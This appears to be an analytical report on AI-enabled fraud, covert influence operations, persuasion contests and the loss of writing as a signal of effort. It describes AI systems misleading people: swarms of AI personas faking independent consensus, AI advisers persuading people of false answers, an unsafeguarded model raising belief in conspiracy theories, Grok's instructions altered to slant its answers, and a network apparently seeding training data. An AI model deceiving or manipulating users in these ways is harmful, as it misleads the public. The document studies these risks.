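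This doesn't rule out a large increase in small frauds, because official figures would mostly miss it. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Long conversations lead to the largest losses, so AI could also have raised the average loss by making them cheaper to hold. The FBI says that investment scammers often use AI to hold thousands of conversations, each of which appears unique to the victim.

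Much more of the money lost to fraud involves cryptocurrency than is known to involve AI. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses reported to the FBI, and for almost half of the increase in losses since 2024. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to collect the money, because criminals can receive large sums from abroad and victims can rarely reverse the payment. Most AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, although the FBI's tables give two different amounts for these losses, $659 million and $742 million.

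Cryptocurrency investment scams alone took $7.2 billion, more than a third of all reported losses. According to the FBI, organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. This forced labour had presumably made long conversations cheap before AI could. If AI only replaces the captive workers, people may lose as much money as before, though the criminals would have less reason to hold anyone captive. AI would add more to losses by helping gangs that have no captive workers and could never have paid for months of conversation with each target.

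## What can one person or small group do with a very large audience?

AI lets one person write a million posts for a few hundred dollars, or run thousands of fake personas, but it doesn't supply an audience. The covert operations that spread furthest did so mostly through news outlets and popular accounts that already had readers. Someone who controls a chatbot with millions of users already has an audience, and can alter its answers to all of them within hours by changing one instruction.

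### Buying more chances

A small share of social media posts get most of the views, and senders can rarely predict which ones will. They can improve their chances of reaching a large audience by posting more. If each post independently has a probability *p* of reaching a million people, the probability that at least one of *n* posts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table assumes that one post in 100,000 reaches a million people. It puts the cost of a post at $0.44 if a person writes it (Musser's figure) and $0.0003 if GPT-6 Luna writes and checks it.

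| Posts | Cost if people write them | Cost if AI writes them | Chance of a success, independent posts | Chance of a success, posts sharing one idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $44 | $0.03 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | $4,400 | $3 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | $44,000 | $30 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | $440,000 | $300 | 99.995% | 10% |

A million independent posts are almost certain to include one that reaches a million people, but similar posts tend to fail together. The last column supposes that every post pushes the same idea, which has a 10% chance of appealing to people. If it does, one post in 10,000 reaches a million people, and if it doesn't, none do. The average is still one in 100,000, but a million posts now have only a 10% chance of producing any success. Dividing them among 20 unrelated ideas would raise that chance to about 88%.

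Platforms also remove or bury posts. If they stopped 99% of a million independent posts, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall to 9.5%. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, in which the operators reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days. Attention is also limited. Ten posts with a million views each take ten million views from other content, so if a thousand operators tried this at once, each post's chance of success would fall.

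The chance also depends heavily on who posts. In an operation that OpenAI calls Fish Food, someone linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but they came from the same batch, so the quality of the AI's writing can't easily explain why one got more than 2,600 times as many views as another. A new account with no followers has far worse odds than the table assumes.

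An operation can publish many posts and still reach mostly a small audience. Russia's Internet Research Agency posted over 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, though more of them were in Russian than in English. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the agency's 2016 Twitter operation, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

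A post that reaches a million different people may still persuade very few of them. Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advert has a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points. A post with the same effect would gain 500 supporters.

### Imitating a crowd

Fake people can make a message more convincing as well as more visible. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. These swarms need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

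Such a swarm would first map a social network and find communities open to its message. Its agents would join them under suitable identities, pick up the local slang and take part for weeks or months. They would then introduce the same idea in many communities and like each other's posts. Members would see people from different backgrounds apparently reaching the same view on their own. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

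Agreement is persuasive because separate opinions normally count as separate evidence. Suppose someone puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 100 and treats each independent endorsement as doubling them. After ten endorsements, the odds are about 10 to 1. If one operator wrote all ten, they should count as one at most, and the odds should be no better than 2 to 100.

Varied text and irregular timing would also make a swarm harder to detect than campaigns that repeat the same wording. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the Internet Research Agency got poor results partly because human staff were expensive and slow, limits that AI could overcome.

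That explanation fits only some of the evidence, because the agency had already produced millions of tweets, and showing more of them to the same 1% of users would have achieved little. A swarm might do better because an agent that joins an existing community can reach its members without having followers of its own, provided that moderators let it in and members listen to newcomers. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and note that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets.

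### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators usually can't tell how many minds a covert influence operation has changed, because they don't know what its operators wanted and many other things affect opinion at the same time. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) therefore proposed measuring how far an operation's messages travel beyond where it first planted them.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
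|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any | A pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news outlets covered it |
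| 4 | Mainstream media | A *Los Angeles Times* article that included tweets from two Russian accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians who repeat the message | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

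A high category on the Breakout Scale doesn't mean that an operation changed many minds. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category 6, although fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up and no one was hurt. The scale also lacks the counterfactual comparison that any rigorous assessment of influence needs, according to SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026). In the formula for total harm, the scale is a rough measure of exposure and gives little information about success.

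### How OpenAI's cases have scored

In the past two and a half years, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations that used its models, and it rates many of them on this scale.

| Operation | Date of report | Category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first five cases | May 2024 | 2 or lower |
| Stop News, Russian-run sites posing as African and British news outlets | October 2024 | 3, lowered to 2 in 2025 |
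| Fish Food, posts for Rybar and other accounts | February 2026 | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone, a defence of an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | February 2026 | Low 4 |
| No Bell, pro-Russian articles on African news sites | February 2026 | Low 4 |
| A Chinese campaign that included false claims about ChatGPT | June 2026 | 1 |
| The fake Israeli think tank | August 2026 | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, Iranian articles under invented names | October 2026 | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
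| Dark Clark, the sham research centre in Latin America | October 2026 | 5 |

Tadepalli calls these operations "hilariously" ineffective but cites only the scores from 2024. Later scores were also low, which supports the argument. Most posts from the Chinese campaign, one of two described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that any popular account had repeated the campaign's claims about ChatGPT. Stop News posted 56 TikTok videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Each got between 87 and 63,300 views, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports no evidence that the videos had any wider impact.

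The four operations in Categories 4 and 5 all got their material into real news outlets. No Bell published articles as "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from a Norwegian university. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he exists. Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. As with Fish Food, access to an established audience seems to have mattered more than the ability to produce text.

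OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Dark Clark, the first operation the company has placed in Category 5. Its operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's education authority and tell schools to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off the capital's supply. The government had to deny the claim, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

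It is hard to say how much of this reach came from AI. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and sometimes took credit in them for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI says both October operations closely resembled operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the Iranian articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Both could be right, because fluent English removes one obstacle to getting an article published, but someone still has to find editors who will take it.

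The rise from Category 2 to Category 5 doesn't establish a trend, since OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and get caught. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators apparently went ahead without it. The scale can also miss quieter operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others.

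Harassment doesn't need a large audience, because it may be aimed at a single person. The Takaichi campaign had almost no audience, with single-digit views on YouTube and at most 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv. But it belonged to a much larger Chinese effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that also tried to silence dissidents. Its operators said they had provoked a critic called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X restricted his account, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason. A few dozen fake people can overwhelm one person or mislead an automated complaints system, even if they would have little effect on an electorate.

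### Fake accounts and real influencers for Nvidia

In November 2026 the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, reported on a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets, or false identities posing as independent people. According to its Model Republic article, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, the accounts had posted thousands of times since November 2025, generally in support of the chipmaker Nvidia. They mostly opposed limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. About 80% appeared to be in the United States, but X warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former American official who favours the limits.

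Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and could not identify who was behind them.

The network was cruder than the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Six accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in almost the same words, and one posted the same reply to a member of Congress three times in eight minutes. Tadepalli doubts that a one-line reply from an unknown account has changed anyone's mind. No one has measured the effect, but the replies could have discouraged critics such as McGuire from posting even if they persuaded no one.

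In a parallel campaign, more than 80 real influencers probably received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including defences of chip sales to China, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Most of their posts didn't mention any payment. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they had 14 million followers in total. That averages about 175,000 each, though some people will follow several of them. Being able to produce text cheaply doesn't give a campaign that following, which is presumably why someone was willing to pay the influencers.

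### Changing a system people already use

A chatbot company writes standing instructions that its language model receives before every conversation. One person can change the answers that all the chatbot's users get by editing these instructions, without finding an audience or maintaining fake accounts.

Several times in 2025, changes to the instructions given to xAI's chatbot Grok affected what it told users. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, xAI blamed another unauthorised change for Grok's remarks about "white genocide". The company then began publishing Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

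In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and did not change the underlying language model. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

Another change that month was much less conspicuous, because someone who asked Grok a question only once would have had no reason to suspect that the answer had just changed. When Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates. *The New York Times* later asked successive versions a set of political questions and found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

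Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a chatbot was instructed to give an answer or gave it by accident. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts, but it was hard to check whether the answer came from those prompts, Grok's instructions or its training.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 0.51% of them concern elections or voting, the share Anthropic found among American users of Claude shortly before the midterms. Changing one instruction could then affect 510,000 election conversations a day. A campaign would have to spend about $1.9 million a day to start as many through Meta adverts, at the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid.

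Reaching a very large audience doesn't guarantee a large effect, as the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion showed, but the risk of discovery may be a greater constraint. A network of fake accounts can keep operating after losing 200 of them. But when a single instruction distorts a chatbot's answers, they can all be traced to the same company, and anyone who saves one has evidence. That is why Grok's most blatant changes lasted hours or days. A small slant on a subject with no agreed answer could last much longer.

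People outside the company can try to influence a chatbot through its training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies the same articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text to train language models. If this works, mass-produced text would be useful even when no one reads it, because a chatbot could repeat its claims to people who would never have visited the sites.

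### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, commissioned the calls. Phillips's campaign denied knowing about them.

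Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he made the recording in less than 20 minutes for $1, and that Kramer paid him $150 for it. Kramer said the whole scheme cost about $500. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that it involved between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, or 2 to 10 cents per call.

AI probably saved Kramer very little money. A human impressionist might also have recorded the message for a few hundred dollars, and the message reached its audience through a list of phone numbers and automated dialling, which campaigns had used for decades. But AI did make a convincing imitation available to someone who didn't know an impressionist willing to record it.

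The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. That is 12,000 times what the scheme cost, or $240 to $1,200 per call. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay his fine. He also faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He argued that he had meant to warn people about AI, and that the primary was meaningless because the national party hadn't approved it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

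No one has established whether the calls reduced turnout. Biden wasn't on the ballot but won as a write-in candidate, with about 64% of roughly 124,000 votes. If one call in a hundred had kept a voter at home, 50 to 250 fewer people would have voted, or at most 0.2% of the total.

The calls had a much clearer effect on the news and on policy. Kramer boasted of getting $5 million worth of attention for his $500, and reports about the calls reached far more people than the calls did. Within three weeks, the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls also cover AI-generated voices. A policy response puts an operation in Category 6 under Nimmo's definition, so the robocall would rank above Dark Clark, even though no one has shown that it stopped anyone from voting.

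## What happens when every side has cheap persuasion?

If persuasion gets cheaper for every side, each side's chance of winning should barely change, but the audience has to cope with many more messages. The balance shifts when one side can persuade more cheaply. The largest cost advantage probably belongs to whoever already has people's attention, rather than to whoever has the best AI. The true side seems to have a modest advantage when people hear skilled advocates for both sides, but not reliably when they hear only one.

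### A contest for one prize

The simplest model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, whose 1980 work started a large literature on lobbying as a contest. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*, such as a contract or control of a government, and each wins in proportion to its share of the persuasion produced. In the version set out in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023), they choose their output at the same time, and each pays for what it produces. If side 1 produces *x*₁ messages at a cost of *c*₁ each, and side 2 produces *x*₂ at *c*₂, side 1's expected profit is

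*V* × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*₁*x*₁

Side 1 adds messages until one more would cost as much as it adds to the side's expected winnings, which happens when *Vx*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁. Side 2 does the same. If both pay *c* per message, each produces *V*/(4*c*) messages and spends *V*/4. If their costs differ, they still spend equal amounts, so the side with cheaper messages produces more of them. Side 1 wins with probability *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The table shows the results for a prize of $1 million.

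| Cost per message | Messages | Spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for both sides | 250,000 each | $250,000 each | 50% each |
| 10 cents for both sides | 2.5 million each | $250,000 each | 50% each |
| 10 cents for side 1, $1 for side 2 | 826,000 and 83,000 | $83,000 each | 91% and 9% |

When the cost of a message falls to 10 cents for both sides, each still expects a profit of $250,000, which is half the prize minus what it spends. But if each message takes someone five seconds to read or delete, the audience now loses about 7,000 hours instead of 700. In the formula for total harm, that loss counts as harm to everyone else.

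Each side has a strong reason to adopt the cheaper technology, because a side that keeps paying $1 per message while its rival pays 10 cents expects a profit of only about $8,000. Both may therefore adopt it even though it benefits neither.

The sides can also deceive many people while their odds of winning stay equal. If each side tricks 100,000 people into voting for it, the election result stays the same, but 200,000 people have voted based on a false belief.

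### How far the two sides cancel out

In the model, the prize is fixed, the audience always sides with someone, and every message has the same weight. In practice, the hundredth message probably persuades less than the first. A common variant accounts for this by raising each side's output to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is one half, a tenfold cost advantage gives a 76% chance of winning instead of 91%.

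The model also combines writing and attention into a single cost. In the invented campaign, writing accounts for only $5 of every $100 spent, so a side with free writing would win with probability 100/(95 + 100), or about 51%, against a rival that still pays for it.

In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) derive formulas like Tullock's from the way an audience might weigh evidence. If a jury compares the strength of the two sides' evidence as a ratio and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, its final belief takes Tullock's form. In another version, each side either finds convincing evidence or finds nothing, and its chance of winning can depend on the difference between the two sides' chances of finding it.

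Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) show that, under one type of difference formula, a side's best level of effort does not depend on how much its rival spends. If the chance of finding evidence grows with the square root of effort, halving the cost of effort makes each side put in four times as much effort and spend twice as much, as long as finding evidence remains uncertain. Equal sides still have even odds, so the prediction that their efforts cancel out is more robust than the prediction that their spending stays the same.

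### Why a ruling group might want a divided public

Tullock's contest ends when one side wins, but *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that must keep governing and may later want the opposite of what it wants now. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite prefers, and it can adopt that policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to change public opinion, but the cost is convex, so moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much.

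In the last period, the elite has no later periods to plan for. Suppose its preferred policy is worth 1 to it, moving a share *x* of the public costs *kx*², and 80% of people oppose the policy. The elite has to win over another 30% of the public, which costs 0.09*k*. At *k* = 25 this costs 2.25, more than the policy is worth, so the elite doesn't try to change opinion. At *k* = 4 it costs 0.36, so the elite raises support to 50%. It stops there because a larger majority would cost more without any added benefit.

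In earlier periods, the elite has another reason to want an even split. Suppose 80% of the public supports the elite's current policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next period. At *k* = 4, reversing that majority would cost 0.36, or 0.18 on average, because the elite will need to do so only half the time. If it spends 0.04 now to lower support to 70%, a later reversal will cost 0.16, or 0.08 on average. The total is 0.12 rather than 0.18, so the elite gains by weakening support for its own policy. At *k* = 25, it would leave the 80% majority alone and accept defeat if its aims changed.

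Kunievsky models a single elite and proves that it never moves public opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion further towards one when persuasion gets cheaper. This holds whether the elite is selfish or public-spirited, because the model assumes only that the elite's aims may change. But polarisation in the model means only how evenly the public is split. A public split evenly over parking fees would count as fully polarised, even if the disagreement were mild and no one disliked the other side.

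### When rivals take turns in power

An even split in public opinion is riskier for an elite that expects to hand power to a rival, because the rival can reverse its policy at almost no cost. In Kunievsky's two-elite model, the elites always want opposite policies and alternate in power. The elite in office may therefore try to build what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival as much as the rival would gain.

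Suppose 60% of the public supports the policy the first elite wants. Its rival will be in power next period, and there is an even chance that the first elite will still want the same policy then. The table shows the first elite's best choice at three costs of persuasion, assuming it values the future as much as the present.

| Cost of persuasion (*k*) | Majority that deters the rival | What the first elite does |
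|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | Raises support to 70% |
| 16 | 75% | Raises support to 75% |
| 4 | 100% | Leaves support at 60% |

At *k* = 25, raising support by ten points costs 0.25 and gives the elite an even chance of a future benefit worth 1. When *k* falls to 16, the rival becomes harder to deter, so the elite builds a larger majority, which leaves the public less divided. At *k* = 4, only unanimity would deter the rival, and achieving it would cost the elite more than it is worth. If the rival then wants to reverse the policy, it moves public support to 50%.

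In this example, as persuasion gets cheaper, polarisation first falls and then rises. Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry also end in an even split when persuasion is very cheap, because neither elite can lock the other out.

Both versions assume that opinion stays where an elite puts it, and the evidence on AI conversations doesn't support that. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If power changes hands every few years, most of the shift in opinion that an elite had spent heavily to create, whether toward a majority or a split, would fade before the elite could use it.

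Moving 30% of a country also looks far beyond what campaigns can do with AI now. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign could win at most 57,000 lasting supporters, about 0.02% of American adults. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. Kunievsky's model seems most relevant to governments that also control schools or broadcasting, and to questions that already divide the public almost evenly.

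### Who can persuade more cheaply

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. Tullock's formula gives a rough idea of how much different kinds of unequal access might matter.

In their experiments, canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages, plus £2.80 for the participant's time. A conversation with AI would cost about £3 and shifted people's views almost twice as much. The table compares AI's advantage over canvassers with the value of a better AI and the value of already having an audience. The estimate for a better AI uses the finding from the 2025 British experiments that ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points. The estimate for an audience uses the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid to start and run a conversation, of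 which only 5 cents was for the AI.

| Advantage over the rival | Persuasion per pound or dollar, compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of canvassers on £140 an hour | 22 times | 96% |
| AI instead of canvassers on £14 an hour | 4 times | 79% |
| AI trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.1 times | 53% |
| Talking to one's own chatbot users instead of recruiting people through adverts | 74 times | 99% |

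The comparison suggests that having the best AI matters much less than having any AI or owning the service that people already use. This fits the 2026 midterms, which Republicans lost despite buying most of the AI adverts. The percentages are not forecasts, because few real voters are equally open to both sides. If returns diminish as in the square-root variant, the 99% falls to 90%.

A legal limit that makes every message more expensive for both sides reverses the effect of cheap persuasion. The audience gets fewer messages, and each side's chance of winning stays the same. If only one side obeys and its costs double, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%. Covert foreign operations are probably the least likely to comply.

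In Tullock's model, a cap on campaign spending, such as Britain's, would not offset one side's better technology. The two sides already spend the same amount, so if both have to spend less, a side whose persuasion costs a tenth as much still wins 91% of the time.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Skaperdas and Vaidya include truth in their model by assuming that the same effort produces stronger evidence for the truthful side. Suppose the truthful side's evidence is twice as strong and the audience starts out neutral. If both sides face the same costs, the truthful side wins two-thirds of the time, however cheap persuasion becomes. If persuasion costs the dishonest side a tenth as much, the dishonest side wins 83% of the time.

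The audience in this model is easy to mislead because it takes evidence at face value, without considering who paid for it. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion about lawsuits, where a just result depends on how much the two sides' efforts influence the outcome compared with the true facts.

Honest senders may face higher costs because they check what they write. In VEX-Bench, generating a text costs about 0.1 cents and checking it costs about 20 cents. At those costs, an honest side that checked every message would win only 1% of the time against a rival that checked none, even if its evidence were twice as strong. But if each side also had to pay $1 to get a message seen, the honest side's chance would rise to 63%, so a high cost of getting attention helps the honest side in this example. Honest senders can also check a message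 once and send it to everyone, so the cost of checking matters mainly for tailored messages.

Experiments in which two AI systems argue opposite sides suggest that truth has some advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever operated commercially. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of human judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

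*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern for claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% when they heard two opposing AI advocates and fell by 1.3% when they heard one.

The advantage was not consistent, though. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of a debate carried over to related questions, but this effect was not statistically significant. When similar judges discussed a case as a panel, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected their wrong answer. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

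These debates also gave both sides equal skill and space, and a reader who had agreed to consider both. If only one person in five heard both sides of a real dispute, and the rest learned nothing, a 16-point gain would shrink to about 3 points across the public.

When people hear only one advocate, the truth may have less of an advantage if that advocate is an AI rather than a human. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, assigned human and AI advisers to argue for true or false answers to questions about science, logic and probability.

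| Adviser | Success when arguing for a true answer | Success when arguing for a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| AI | 78% | 63% |

AI advisers were almost twice as successful as humans when arguing for false answers, but only a fifth more successful when arguing for true ones. Having the true answer therefore helped AI advisers less than it helped humans, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the reason may be that people struggle to defend what they don't believe. Human advisers who argued for a false answer they had themselves rejected succeeded only 26% of the time.

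Listeners could learn to distrust a bad adviser only if someone told them the right answers. In another of these experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether an AI could talk people out of a correct answer they were confident about. When participants had received feedback after each earlier conversation, an AI that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Voters rarely get such quick and clear feedback on a political claim.

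Evidence seems to be what persuades people, but this does not necessarily favour the truth, because invented evidence can work too. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI became much worse at reducing belief in conspiracy theories when it had to argue without evidence, while warning people that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size.

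A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims still helped, leaving belief in the conspiracy theory 5.8 points lower than at the start. But the correction had an advantage, because it came last and participants learned that the first AI had misled them.

Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to post. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write social media posts about the theory before and after talking to one of four newer AI models. Arguments against the theory lowered the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Costello and colleagues suggest this could favour accurate information even if bots on both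 sides compete, although a campaign that posts through its own fake accounts has less need for real people to share its claims.

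## What is lost when good writing no longer shows effort?

AI-assisted writing can do harm even when everyone who uses it is honest. Readers used to be able to infer from a careful letter that the writer had put effort into it. AI can now produce such letters easily, so readers can no longer make that inference, even when someone did write the letter without AI. The best evidence comes from an online job market, where researchers estimate that losing this information entirely would shift a good deal of work from abler to less able people but reduce the market's total value by only about 1%.

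### Why effort is informative

A costly signal is an act that conveys information about the sender because it is harder for some senders than for others. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as the example. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that an act doesn't work as a signal if it is equally hard for every kind of sender.

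Suppose half the programmers in a market do work worth $200 and the other half $100. Employers can't tell the two groups apart, and competition makes employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. A letter that shows a real grasp of the job takes a strong programmer $30 worth of time and a weak one $120. If employers pay $200 to people who send such a letter and $100 to everyone else, a strong programmer who writes one ends up with $170 instead of $100. A weak programmer would end up with $80 instead of $100, so only strong programmers write the letter.

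Now suppose AI makes the letter cheaper. Once it costs weak programmers less than $100, some of them start writing one too. At $80, a quarter of them do, which lowers the pay for people with a letter to $180 and leaves the other weak programmers with nothing to gain by writing one. Below $50, they all write one, everyone gets $150, and employers learn nothing from the letter, even though it still costs something to write.

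When letters are free, strong programmers get $150 instead of $170, and weak ones get $150 instead of $100. The average rises from $135 to $150 because nobody spends time on letters any more. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* draws the same lesson from Spence, that a market can produce too much information because what employers learn may be worth less to society than it costs to provide. In the example, employers hire everybody anyway, so the letters only affect how much each programmer is paid. Free letters do cause a loss to society when it matters who does which job.

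### What employers paid for a tailored application

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested for such a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood the task's complexity. The other four covered general quality, including clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific questions counted double, but scored zero if the applicant had sent almost the same text elsewhere. Before ChatGPT, applicants took an average of a minute and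 a half to read the post and write a proposal, and those who took longer scored higher.

Employers valued that minute and a half. A score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, against an average bid of about $149. Employers seem to have cared only about tailoring, since the general quality of the writing had no detectable effect on its own. After March 2024, a standard deviation was worth about $15. The drop from $26 to about $15 understates the change, because scores had also become more spread out. One point on the 18-point scale fell in value from about $9 to about $3. High scores also stopped predicting whether the person hired would complete the job successfully.

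Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals, so that employers could choose only by price and visible traits such as reputation. In the table, surplus means what people gain from a hire beyond what it costs them.

| Outcome | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
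| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

The total loss is small despite the large redistribution, because most of what the most able workers lose goes to someone else. Employers get weaker workers but pay them less. The workers who replace the most able tend to have lower costs of doing the work, and nobody has to spend time on proposals.

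The 1% figure might not carry over to ordinary employment, where a bad hire for a permanent post can cost the employer for years, much longer than a bad hire for a $150 task. Galdin and Silbert also had to infer ability from the prices applicants asked and the effort they put into applying, so a brilliant programmer who writes lazy proposals would count as less able in their model.

### Who loses when employers stop reading letters

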